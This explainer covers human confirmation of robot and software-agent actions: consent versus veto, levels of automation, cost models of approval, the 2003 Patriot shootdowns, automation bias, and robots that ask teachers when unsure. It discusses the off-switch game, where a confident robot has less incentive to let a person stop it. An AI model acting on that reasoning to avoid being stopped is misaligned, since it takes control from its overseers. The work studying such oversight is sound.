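# Human confirmation of robot actions as a safety mechanism, and the risk of rubber-stamping

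## What it means to ask a human before a robot acts

Human confirmation is a safety rule that forbids a robot from carrying out a given action until a person has approved it. Engineers use the rule for actions that could hurt someone or be impossible to reverse. They apply it to robots with arms and wheels, and also to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. How well the rule works depends on the person who answers. Someone who gets the same question a hundred times a day may start to say yes without looking. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them well enough to tell a harmful one from a harmless one.

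*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot whose owner tells it to place the bowl in the microwave. There are several bowls on the counter, and one is metal, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model plans for the robot by writing out possible next steps, such as putting in the plastic bowl or putting in the metal one. These steps are the proposal. The software drops the options in which the model has little confidence. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot pauses and asks the person in ordinary language which to choose. Each such question is a request, and the person who answers it is the approver. If the approver picks the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead. If none of the options is right, the approver halts the robot, which is safe because the bowls are still on the counter.

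This robot asks only when it is unsure. A stricter rule would make it ask before every use of the microwave, even when only one option is left, which would catch some of the cases where the model is confident but wrong. Ren and colleagues prove that their robot will, with high probability, complete at least a chosen share of its tasks, assuming that the person always answers correctly.

### Consent and veto

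Under consent, the robot waits until a person says yes, while under veto it acts unless the person says no in time. If the approver doesn't answer, perhaps because they have left the kitchen, the robot acts only under veto.

*Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue experiment that used both defaults. A person supervised a robot through its camera feed alone. After each action the robot beeped and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. If the ten seconds passed in silence, one version of the robot carried out the next step of its own plan, while the other went on waiting. (Only the first version could plan, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the default.)

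*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation at a time when many people thought of a system as either automated or not. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the short version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

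Level 5 (consent) and level 6 (veto) differ only in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Up to level 5 the machine waits, and from level 6 on it acts. An approver who falls asleep therefore blocks every action under consent and allows every action under veto, so consent is the safer default wherever leaving the machine idle does no harm. But consent doesn't protect against an approver who is awake and says yes out of habit.

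Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table of 1978, which contains details that the short version of the scale leaves out. At level 6 the computer had to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the short version gives the human only a limited time to object. But the table listed no stop function for the human to use. Its title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", and robot tasks are rarely that small. A person who approves "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" is approving reaching for the bowl, gripping it, opening the door and setting the timer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly says of agents in general that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

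Sheridan wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016) that he and Verplank had never meant the scale as guidance for designers. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects to its single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A kitchen robot that does the whole job itself but stops at the microwave door to ask for approval comes close to that.

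Newer documents use other words for the same arrangement. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reserves the phrase "human-in-the-loop" for systems that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels for software agents. It calls the user at the fourth level an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. It lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for that level.

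### Robots that learn from a teacher

The scale starts from a machine that already has something to suggest. In the microwave case, the suggestion comes from a language model. Many other robots get theirs through learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, in which engineers train a robot on examples of a person, known as the teacher, doing the task. The teacher might guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it from a distance. At each moment, the robot records its sensor readings and what the teacher does. Training then produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A good policy can cope with a bowl in a spot where the teacher never placed one. But the recordings don't include the reasons for the teacher's movements. If a teacher avoids metal because it is dangerous in a microwave, every bowl in the recordings happens to be plastic, and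 nothing in them shows that the material mattered.

### The case for asking

The person may know things that the robot cannot sense. For example, a cook may remember that the white bowl has a metal rim under its glaze, or that the microwave has been sparking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this choice. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Asking is worth 5 on average if the person always answers correctly, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. If the person answers wrongly half the time, asking is also worth 0 on average.

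The benefit of asking also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good has an expected payoff of 9.8 from acting at once, but only 9.4 from asking someone who answers wrongly one time in twenty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a robot that is very certain of what an unreliable person wants has less incentive to let that person stop it, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. A fixed rule to ask would help most when the robot is confident but wrong, because it will then calculate that it need not ask.

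Some actions also cannot be undone. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes three versions of a home device that keeps a medication record. The first asks the user to confirm each entry before recording it, the second records entries automatically and shows an undo button, and the third records automatically and asks for no confirmation. For a log entry, an undo button gives much of the protection of confirmation with less effort from the user. But a robot that hands someone the wrong pill cannot reverse the mistake once the person has swallowed it. Confirmation is worth the effort when undoing an action is impossible or would come too late.

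Waiting for a human to confirm an action is often only a minor inconvenience. A half-minute pause at a kitchen counter does far less harm than a fire that destroys the kitchen.

The last reason is responsibility. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software agents, lists human authority among the grounds for review, alongside contextual judgment and unclear intent. Confirmation means that someone entitled to allow the action has done so, and others can later ask that person why. On its own, this is probably the weakest reason, because an approver who couldn't judge the action can still be blamed for it without anyone being safer.

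### What the approver needs

All of this assumes that the robot can wait safely. The robot at the counter can, but a robot halfway across the room with a pan of boiling oil, or a drone with only minutes of battery left, may not be able to, because stopping carries its own risks. Designers therefore have to make the robot ask while it can still stop safely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the extreme case, in which an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, as "notification rather than control".

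The approver also needs time. Inagaki describes the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which issues instructions to climb or descend that pilots are expected to start following within five seconds. The system is at level 4 because it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. Five seconds may be enough to follow well-rehearsed advice, but it leaves very little time to check that advice.

The approver also needs evidence. According to Johnson and colleagues, a person who approves an action depends on the machine for the action itself, the reasoning behind it and the machine's level of confidence. A request that reads "Proceed?" supplies none of these. A photograph of the chosen bowl is better, but it comes from the robot's own camera. If the robot can't see the metal rim, the photograph won't show it either, and an approver in another room, like the supervisor in the rescue experiment, can only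 confirm what the robot already registered. The argument that a person knows things the robot doesn't works best when the approver has some independent view of the scene.

Finally, the approver has to be free to refuse. A worker whose manager counts every refusal as lost production has good reasons not to refuse. Confirmation can also fail when the approver is the person who gave the order. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. In the follow-up round, a scripted person answered the robot's question. Unless the instruction was ambiguous, the reply was always "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead", even when the instruction was unsafe. Derner wanted to see whether insistence would push the robot into carrying out the instruction. People do insist in this way, and asking someone who has already made up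 their mind offers little protection.

### What a request is worth

An approver's catch rate is the share of harmful requests they refuse, and it measures how much protection they provide. It is easy to confuse with the approval rate, which is the share of all requests they accept and does not measure protection.

To put a value on a request, compare a robot that asks with one that simply acts. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful, d the catch rate and L the loss that a correct refusal avoids. On average, asking then saves p·d·L per request. Some refusals will be mistakes. If f is the rate at which the approver wrongly refuses harmless actions and k is the cost of each such refusal, the mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·k per request. Asking itself costs c every time. The value of a request is

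V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·k − c

The idea comes from signal detection, the theory of telling real alarms from false ones. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman used the same factors to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures: the odds of misses and false alarms, the consequences of each, and how common failures are. Besides wages, the term c can include the mental effort of being interrupted, as in *The Oversight Game* (2025), where the human makes that effort whether they trust the machine or step in.

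Setting V to zero gives the catch rate at which asking just breaks even:

d* = [(1 − p)·f·k + c] / (p·L)

If the catch rate is below d*, asking is worse than letting the robot act unasked. When harm is rare and mild, d* is above 1, and even a perfect approver is not worth the interruption. If the catch rate is zero, V is negative regardless of the other values. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) reaches the same result from the machine's side. If the human would not step in anyway, asking has only a downside, so the machine in the model never asks. Some simpler rules omit the catch rate. In the plainest version of the cost model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review. This is the formula above with d = 1 and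 f = 0, which assumes that reviewers never make a mistake.

Suppose two approvers each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Asking counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong refusal as 5 and a harmful action as 500.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | 20 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
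| Break-even catch rate | 22% | 23% |
| Value per request | +3.40 | −0.64 |

A and B each approve 971 requests. With A, the robot's owner gains on average from each request, but with B, the owner would do better to let the robot act without asking. If a harmful action cost 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even rate would drop to about 2 percent and even B's requests would be worth making, though B would still approve nine in ten harmful actions. A positive V means only that asking is better than letting the robot act without asking, and forbidding the action may be far better than either.

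Derner's system lets a robot carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask a person about it. The operator sets a penalty for each outcome. For an unsafe instruction, the penalty is 20 for carrying it out and 2 for asking about it. For a clear and safe one, it is 4 for refusing and 1 for asking. Asking is penalized more when the instruction is unsafe because a person who insists may get the robot to go ahead. The system picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is safe, the robot executes it when the chance of danger is below about 5 percent, refuses when it is above 60 percent, and asks in between. In text-only tests with three small language models, the system executed none of 142 unsafe instructions.

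Derner also proves that asking is the best choice when the cost of the question, plus the expected cost of whatever still goes wrong after the answer, is lower than both the cost of executing and the cost of refusing. Suppose approvers A and B answer this robot's questions, their word is final, and each question has a cost of 1. Using Derner's costs for executing and refusing, and ignoring wrong refusals, asking A is best when the chance of danger is between about 6 and 50 percent. Asking B is never best, so the robot should execute when the chance is below about 17 percent and refuse when it is above.

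### Telling the two approvers apart

An employer who looks only at the log of answers cannot see any of this. The approval rate equals 1 − p·d − (1 − p)·f, so when one request in a hundred is harmful, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 percent lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. An approver who never made a mistake would still approve 99 percent of requests. A high approval rate alone therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, and the example of B, who refused exactly as often as A, shows that a lower rate does not prove care either.

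Even B's one catch is weak evidence of careful review, because someone who refused 29 of the 1,000 requests at random would refuse at least one of the ten harmful ones about a quarter of the time. To measure the catch rate, an investigator needs many more than ten harmful requests and has to know which ones they are. The simplest way to know is to plant some.

It is hard to know which requests were harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of software agents by risk and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. People probably agree more easily that a fire in a microwave is harmful than that a software command is risky, but many robot actions fall between the two. For those, an approver's catch rate will depend partly on who decided which requests were harmful.

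## Airline pilots and Patriot missile crews who approved what the machine proposed

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in a flight simulator. During the descents, air traffic control sent the pilots clearances, which are instructions such as a new altitude or route. The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry them out, and the pilot could accept or reject the proposal. Each descent contained a different planted conflict, meaning something in the clearance or the proposal that the pilot should have stopped.

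An earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* by Olson and Sarter (1999), describes these conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in a way the pilot didn't want. The researchers also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

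The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts, and most often missed those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

Boredom probably doesn't explain much of this, because every descent contained a conflict, far more than these pilots would meet on ordinary flights. Blind faith in the automation doesn't explain it either. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller is understandably slower to question a clearance. It is less obvious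 why distrust of the automation would make detection worse, but perhaps those pilots used it less and knew less about how it behaved.

### Checking for what one expects

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) points to a change in how pilots check their instruments as a reason they would miss an extra action by the automation more easily than a missing one. Pilots used to scan their instruments in general. In highly automated cockpits, they predict what the automation will do and then look at the particular indications that would confirm it.

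Checking for an expected change works when the automation does too little. A pilot who expects the aircraft to slow down will look at the airspeed and see that it hasn't changed. But when the automation does everything the pilot expected and something else as well, every check succeeds, because the extra action shows up where the pilot has no reason to look.

Olson gives the example of a runway change. When a pilot enters the new runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because these may no longer be appropriate. The pilot doesn't expect this and often doesn't check for it. The computer can show only a small part of its data at once, so to find the deletion, the pilot would have to suspect it and remember which page shows it.

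A kitchen robot could cause the same kind of mistake. Someone who approves putting a plastic bowl in the microwave will look at the bowl. If the robot makes room for the bowl by moving a glass jug onto a hot stove, the approver has no reason to look at the stove.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew watches tracks, the symbols for objects the radar is following. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode the operator has only a veto.

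The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system built to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and Hawley found in early studies that its software was unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the response. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war and began to rely on automatic mode more than it should have. He wrote a paper warning against this in 1992. The laboratory published a report under the same title, *The Human Side of Automation* by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), after automatic mode had contributed to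 the deaths of three airmen.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms. About half of all alarms would then have been false, even though the system would have classified more than 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly.

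### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired when no answer came.

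It is not clear which mode the battery was in. The ministry wrote that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests consent, but did not name the mode. The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, and Hawley blames the use of automatic mode for contributing to both shootdowns. (The ministry also called the battery "autonomous", but this referred to its working without its own communications link to headquarters.)

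The crew could check very little in that minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters by radio through a nearby battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of identification signal the aircraft might have answered. The other kind was working at their own battery, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen.

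The lack of a response must have looked to the crew like confirmation, but the Patriot's software had already used it, along with the flight path, to classify the object as a hostile missile. The crew's check therefore depended on the same broken transmitter as the classification. A photograph from the kitchen robot's own camera has the same weakness as a check.

The British board also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. A Tornado beginning its descent met these criteria. If the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting also seemed more dangerous to them than firing, since a real missile would have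 hit them. The US investigation found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This in effect added a consent step to a veto system, because no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

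On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their ship from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one for a ballistic missile and reported it to its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading for its own position. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile, according to the military's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

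There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. If that happened, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both batteries.

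The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptors flew towards a missile that didn't exist, and one found the F/A-18 with its own seeker and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

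The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. However, according to the military's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

In that account, nobody asked the director whether to fire at this track. The director approved returning a launcher to ready, and the system did that and also launched a missile. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed this type of conflict, where the system does more than was approved, most often. A consent step can fail this way when it is attached to the wrong action. Returning a launcher to ready was necessary for firing, but the person giving the order didn't think of it as permission to fire.

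An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. According to NBC News, White's father said that less than ten seconds passed between the launch and the hit, which would have left very little time to recognise the mistake and act on it. Central Command, which ran the war, took no disciplinary action.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war were against friendly aircraft. The total counts only the occasions when a missile was fired and leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised and rejected, so it can't be used to work out how often crews caught the system's mistakes.

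### Automation bias and complacency

Hawley led the Army laboratory's study of the crews' performance. In *Not by widgets alone* in the Armed Forces Journal (2011), he names automation bias, which he defines as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation", as one of the main causes of the shootdowns. He puts much of the responsibility on the designers, who automated whatever they could and left the crews to supervise the rest, and on the commanders and trainers who encouraged the crews to trust the automation.

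Researchers usually define automation bias more narrowly, as a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine closely enough, and it appears mostly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

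Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. The person gets less practice at the task but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

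The Patriot crews were in this position. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that in that minute they had to work out what was happening before they could decide whether to intervene.

I think automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, if the narrower definition is right, because the crew had almost no evidence against the machine's classification. Their trust was a problem mainly because it gave them no reason to wait for more evidence. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge. The Army board believed there was enough evidence to abort after launch, but Hawley believed this was clear only afterwards.

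### Looking without understanding

People can rubber-stamp an error even after looking at the information that would reveal it. In a simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Unlike the pilots who never checked their altitude restrictions after a runway change, these pilots did look, so an employer who recorded only which pages they opened would have counted them as careful.

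Operators can also read the numbers and draw the wrong conclusion. In 1988 the US Navy ship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after several crew members mistakenly reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* describes one possible reason. The ship's computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew would then have asked about the old number and received accurate information about the wrong plane. Or they may have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

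These failures need different remedies. A reminder to check would help a pilot who hasn't opened the page, but one who is already looking at it would need a clearer page. Neither remedy would have done much to help the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they needed information from outside their own battery.

### Whether better feedback and training help

One reply is that people can catch a machine's mistakes if they get clear feedback and proper training, and the case for feedback is fairly strong. Olson and Sarter traced the pilots' misses partly to poor feedback, based on how the pilots performed and what they said. The British board thought it likely that a better view of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. A plain warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have saved White. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard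 *Automation* (2003) requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode and intent.

The Army changed the controls by adding a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic firing even when launchers are not on standby. Operators must explicitly consent to an engagement, so permission to fire is no longer implied by another order. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of failure in the identification equipment.

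The evidence for training is weaker. Hawley's team tested a course for soldiers from a Patriot unit that used expert instructors and repeated practice designed to build judgement instead of drilling fixed procedures. Hawley's article in the Armed Forces Journal reports positive results but gives no figures for how many false tracks the soldiers caught. Units bought some of the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

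By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching trainees how to question its classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Hawley writes that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. He had come to doubt that anyone could train a crew well enough to supervise such a system reliably.

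*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews would probably not have made the Patriot much safer in 2003, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule it. This seems right about the Tornado but is less convincing about the F/A-18, where a director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode could have avoided the launch by not giving the order.

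Lack of time is the hardest problem to fix. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get that approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. In such an attack, a crew that examined each request could be overwhelmed before answering them all.

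## A robot that asks its teacher when it is unsure

A person is less likely to say yes out of habit if the questions are few and worth asking. A robot can ask fewer questions if it can tell which situations it has already mastered. Chernova and Veloso (2009) built a learning method on this idea in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*. Their robot starts with no knowledge of the task and practises it in front of a teacher, acting alone when it is confident and otherwise stopping for help.

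From the teacher's demonstrations, the software trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The classes here are the actions open to the robot, so for any new situation the classifier returns one action and a number for its confidence in that action. Each time the robot finishes an action, it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads its sensors.
2. It measures how far the new situation is from the most similar one in its demonstrations.
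3. It runs the classifier to get an action and a confidence.
4. If the distance is below one threshold and the confidence is above another, it carries out the action.
5. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher to show it what to do. It adds the answer to its demonstrations, retrains the classifier, updates the thresholds and does what the teacher showed.

At first the confidence threshold is infinite, so the robot asks about everything. The questions become rarer as the demonstrations accumulate.

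The robot asks its teacher to supply an action, not to accept a proposed one as a pilot does. The teacher therefore can't answer with a reflexive yes, though a tired teacher could still press the usual key without looking. This is also a weaker form of consent, because the robot keeps reading its sensors while it waits and carries on without an answer if the scene changes into one where it is confident.

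The teacher can also correct the robot after it has acted alone. Suppose a driving robot gets too close to the car ahead. The teacher indicates that it should have changed lanes, and the software attaches this correction to the earlier moment when the robot decided to drive on. The robot learns both that it made a mistake and what it should have done instead.

### How the robot sets its thresholds

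The distance threshold is meant to catch situations unlike anything the teacher has shown, which confidence alone can miss. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have no examples. Chernova and Veloso therefore calculated the average distance from each demonstration to its nearest neighbour, and had the robot ask whenever a new situation was more than three times that distance from the nearest demonstration.

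The confidence threshold is for ambiguous situations, where similar demonstrations point to different actions. This can happen because the sensors are noisy or because the teacher sees something the robot can't. It can also happen when either action is fine. If a teacher dodges an obstacle to the left once and to the right the next time, the robot has conflicting examples and will keep asking what to do there. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to recognise such choices.

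To set the confidence threshold, the software tests the classifier on demonstrations held back from training and averages its confidence in the ones it gets wrong. If the classifier wrongly chose "turn left" in three of those situations, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the robot would ask whenever its confidence in turning left was 0.6 or lower. It would still make a mistake like the one at 0.7 without asking. Chernova and Veloso used the average so that a few noisy examples wouldn't dominate, and they note that a designer who wants more caution could use the maximum.

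The software repeats this for every decision boundary, meaning each border that the classifier draws around a group of situations. In earlier systems, an engineer picked one threshold by hand for everything. Chernova and Veloso show three ways this can go wrong. In their first example, the situations for two actions don't overlap and the classifier sorts every one correctly, but a fixed threshold still marks 28 percent of them as uncertain, so the robot would ask about things it already knows. In the second, the situations do overlap, and a fixed threshold lets the robot act in the overlapping region, where it should ask. In the third, the threshold suits one action but marks 42 percent of the situations for the other as uncertain, because those are more spread out. Raising a single threshold to fix the second example would make the first and third worse. With separate thresholds, the robot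 stops asking needlessly in the first and third examples and does ask in the overlapping region of the second.

### The highway experiment

Chernova and Veloso tested the method in a driving simulator. The robot's car travelled at a constant 60 miles per hour on a highway where all the other cars went 20 to 40. It couldn't brake, so it had to avoid them by staying in its lane or moving one lane left or right. Its inputs were its own lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes, with some noise added.

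Every version of the robot began with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of the teacher's driving. The researchers then compared five ways of collecting more demonstrations. The collision figures in the table show the share of time the trained car spent touching another car on a test road. A car that drove straight ahead in the middle lane and hit everything there would score 30 percent, while the teacher had no collisions.

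| How the robot got its demonstrations | Demonstrations in total | Collisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher chose what to show | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The robot asked, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The robot asked, with separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The robot asked and the teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The first method is the closest to passive learning, in which the robot learns from whatever the teacher chooses to show it. The teacher had to guess what the robot still needed, and progress was erratic. After 500 demonstrations, the car mostly drove on the empty left shoulder and had few collisions. After 600, it had moved back to the centre lane and had a collision rate of 38.8 percent, worse than driving straight ahead. A robot that asked the teacher when it was unsure, using separate thresholds, needed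 fewer than half as many demonstrations and ended up with slightly fewer collisions.

The full method, in which the robot also asks questions, led to 188 collisions during training, against 278 for corrections alone, because a robot that learns only from corrections has to make the mistakes first. Both methods in the table ended without collisions, but the full method took 156 more demonstrations. Many of the extra questions were about situations in which the robot would have done the right thing anyway. They may not be worth the effort in a simulator, but on a real road, avoiding 90 collisions would easily justify them.

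In the full method, the robot's own requests produced 83 percent of the demonstrations, most of them early on. By the last hundred demonstrations, the robot was confident almost everywhere, and 73 percent of those hundred came from the teacher's corrections.

This is good evidence that a robot can choose useful questions, but much weaker evidence about the people who answer them. The only teacher was one of the two researchers. The full training took about an hour and a half, which is short compared with a working day. The simulator paused whenever the robot asked for help, which a real car at 60 miles per hour cannot do.

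### KnowNo and conformal prediction

A confidence of 0.8 has a clear meaning only if the robot is calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is that a calibrated robot succeeds in 80 percent of the attempts for which it reports 80 percent confidence. Language models are often overconfident. KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues built for the robot with the microwave, accounts for this by measuring how the model's scores relate to right answers on example tasks. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even when the scores are poorly calibrated.

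First, the engineers collect N example tasks and mark the right option in each. The language model gives every option a score between 0 and 1. For example task i, the software calculates how far the right option fell short of a perfect score:

κᵢ = 1 − (score of the right option)

The engineers also choose ε, the share of failures they will accept. The software sorts the N values of κ from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the quantile q̂. On a new task, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least

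1 − q̂

As in the microwave example, it asks if more than one is left.

Suppose there are 19 example tasks and the engineers accept failure in 20 percent of new tasks. The position is then (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 16. If the sixteenth smallest κ is 0.80, the cut-off is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The table applies this cut-off in three invented kitchens, where the person always means the plastic bowl.

| Option | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Kitchen 3 |
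|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Metal bowl | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Ceramic bowl | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Options kept | Plastic, metal | Plastic | Metal |
| What the robot does | Asks | Uses the plastic bowl | Uses the metal bowl |

The robot asks its teacher in the first kitchen and correctly acts alone in the second. In the third, it puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

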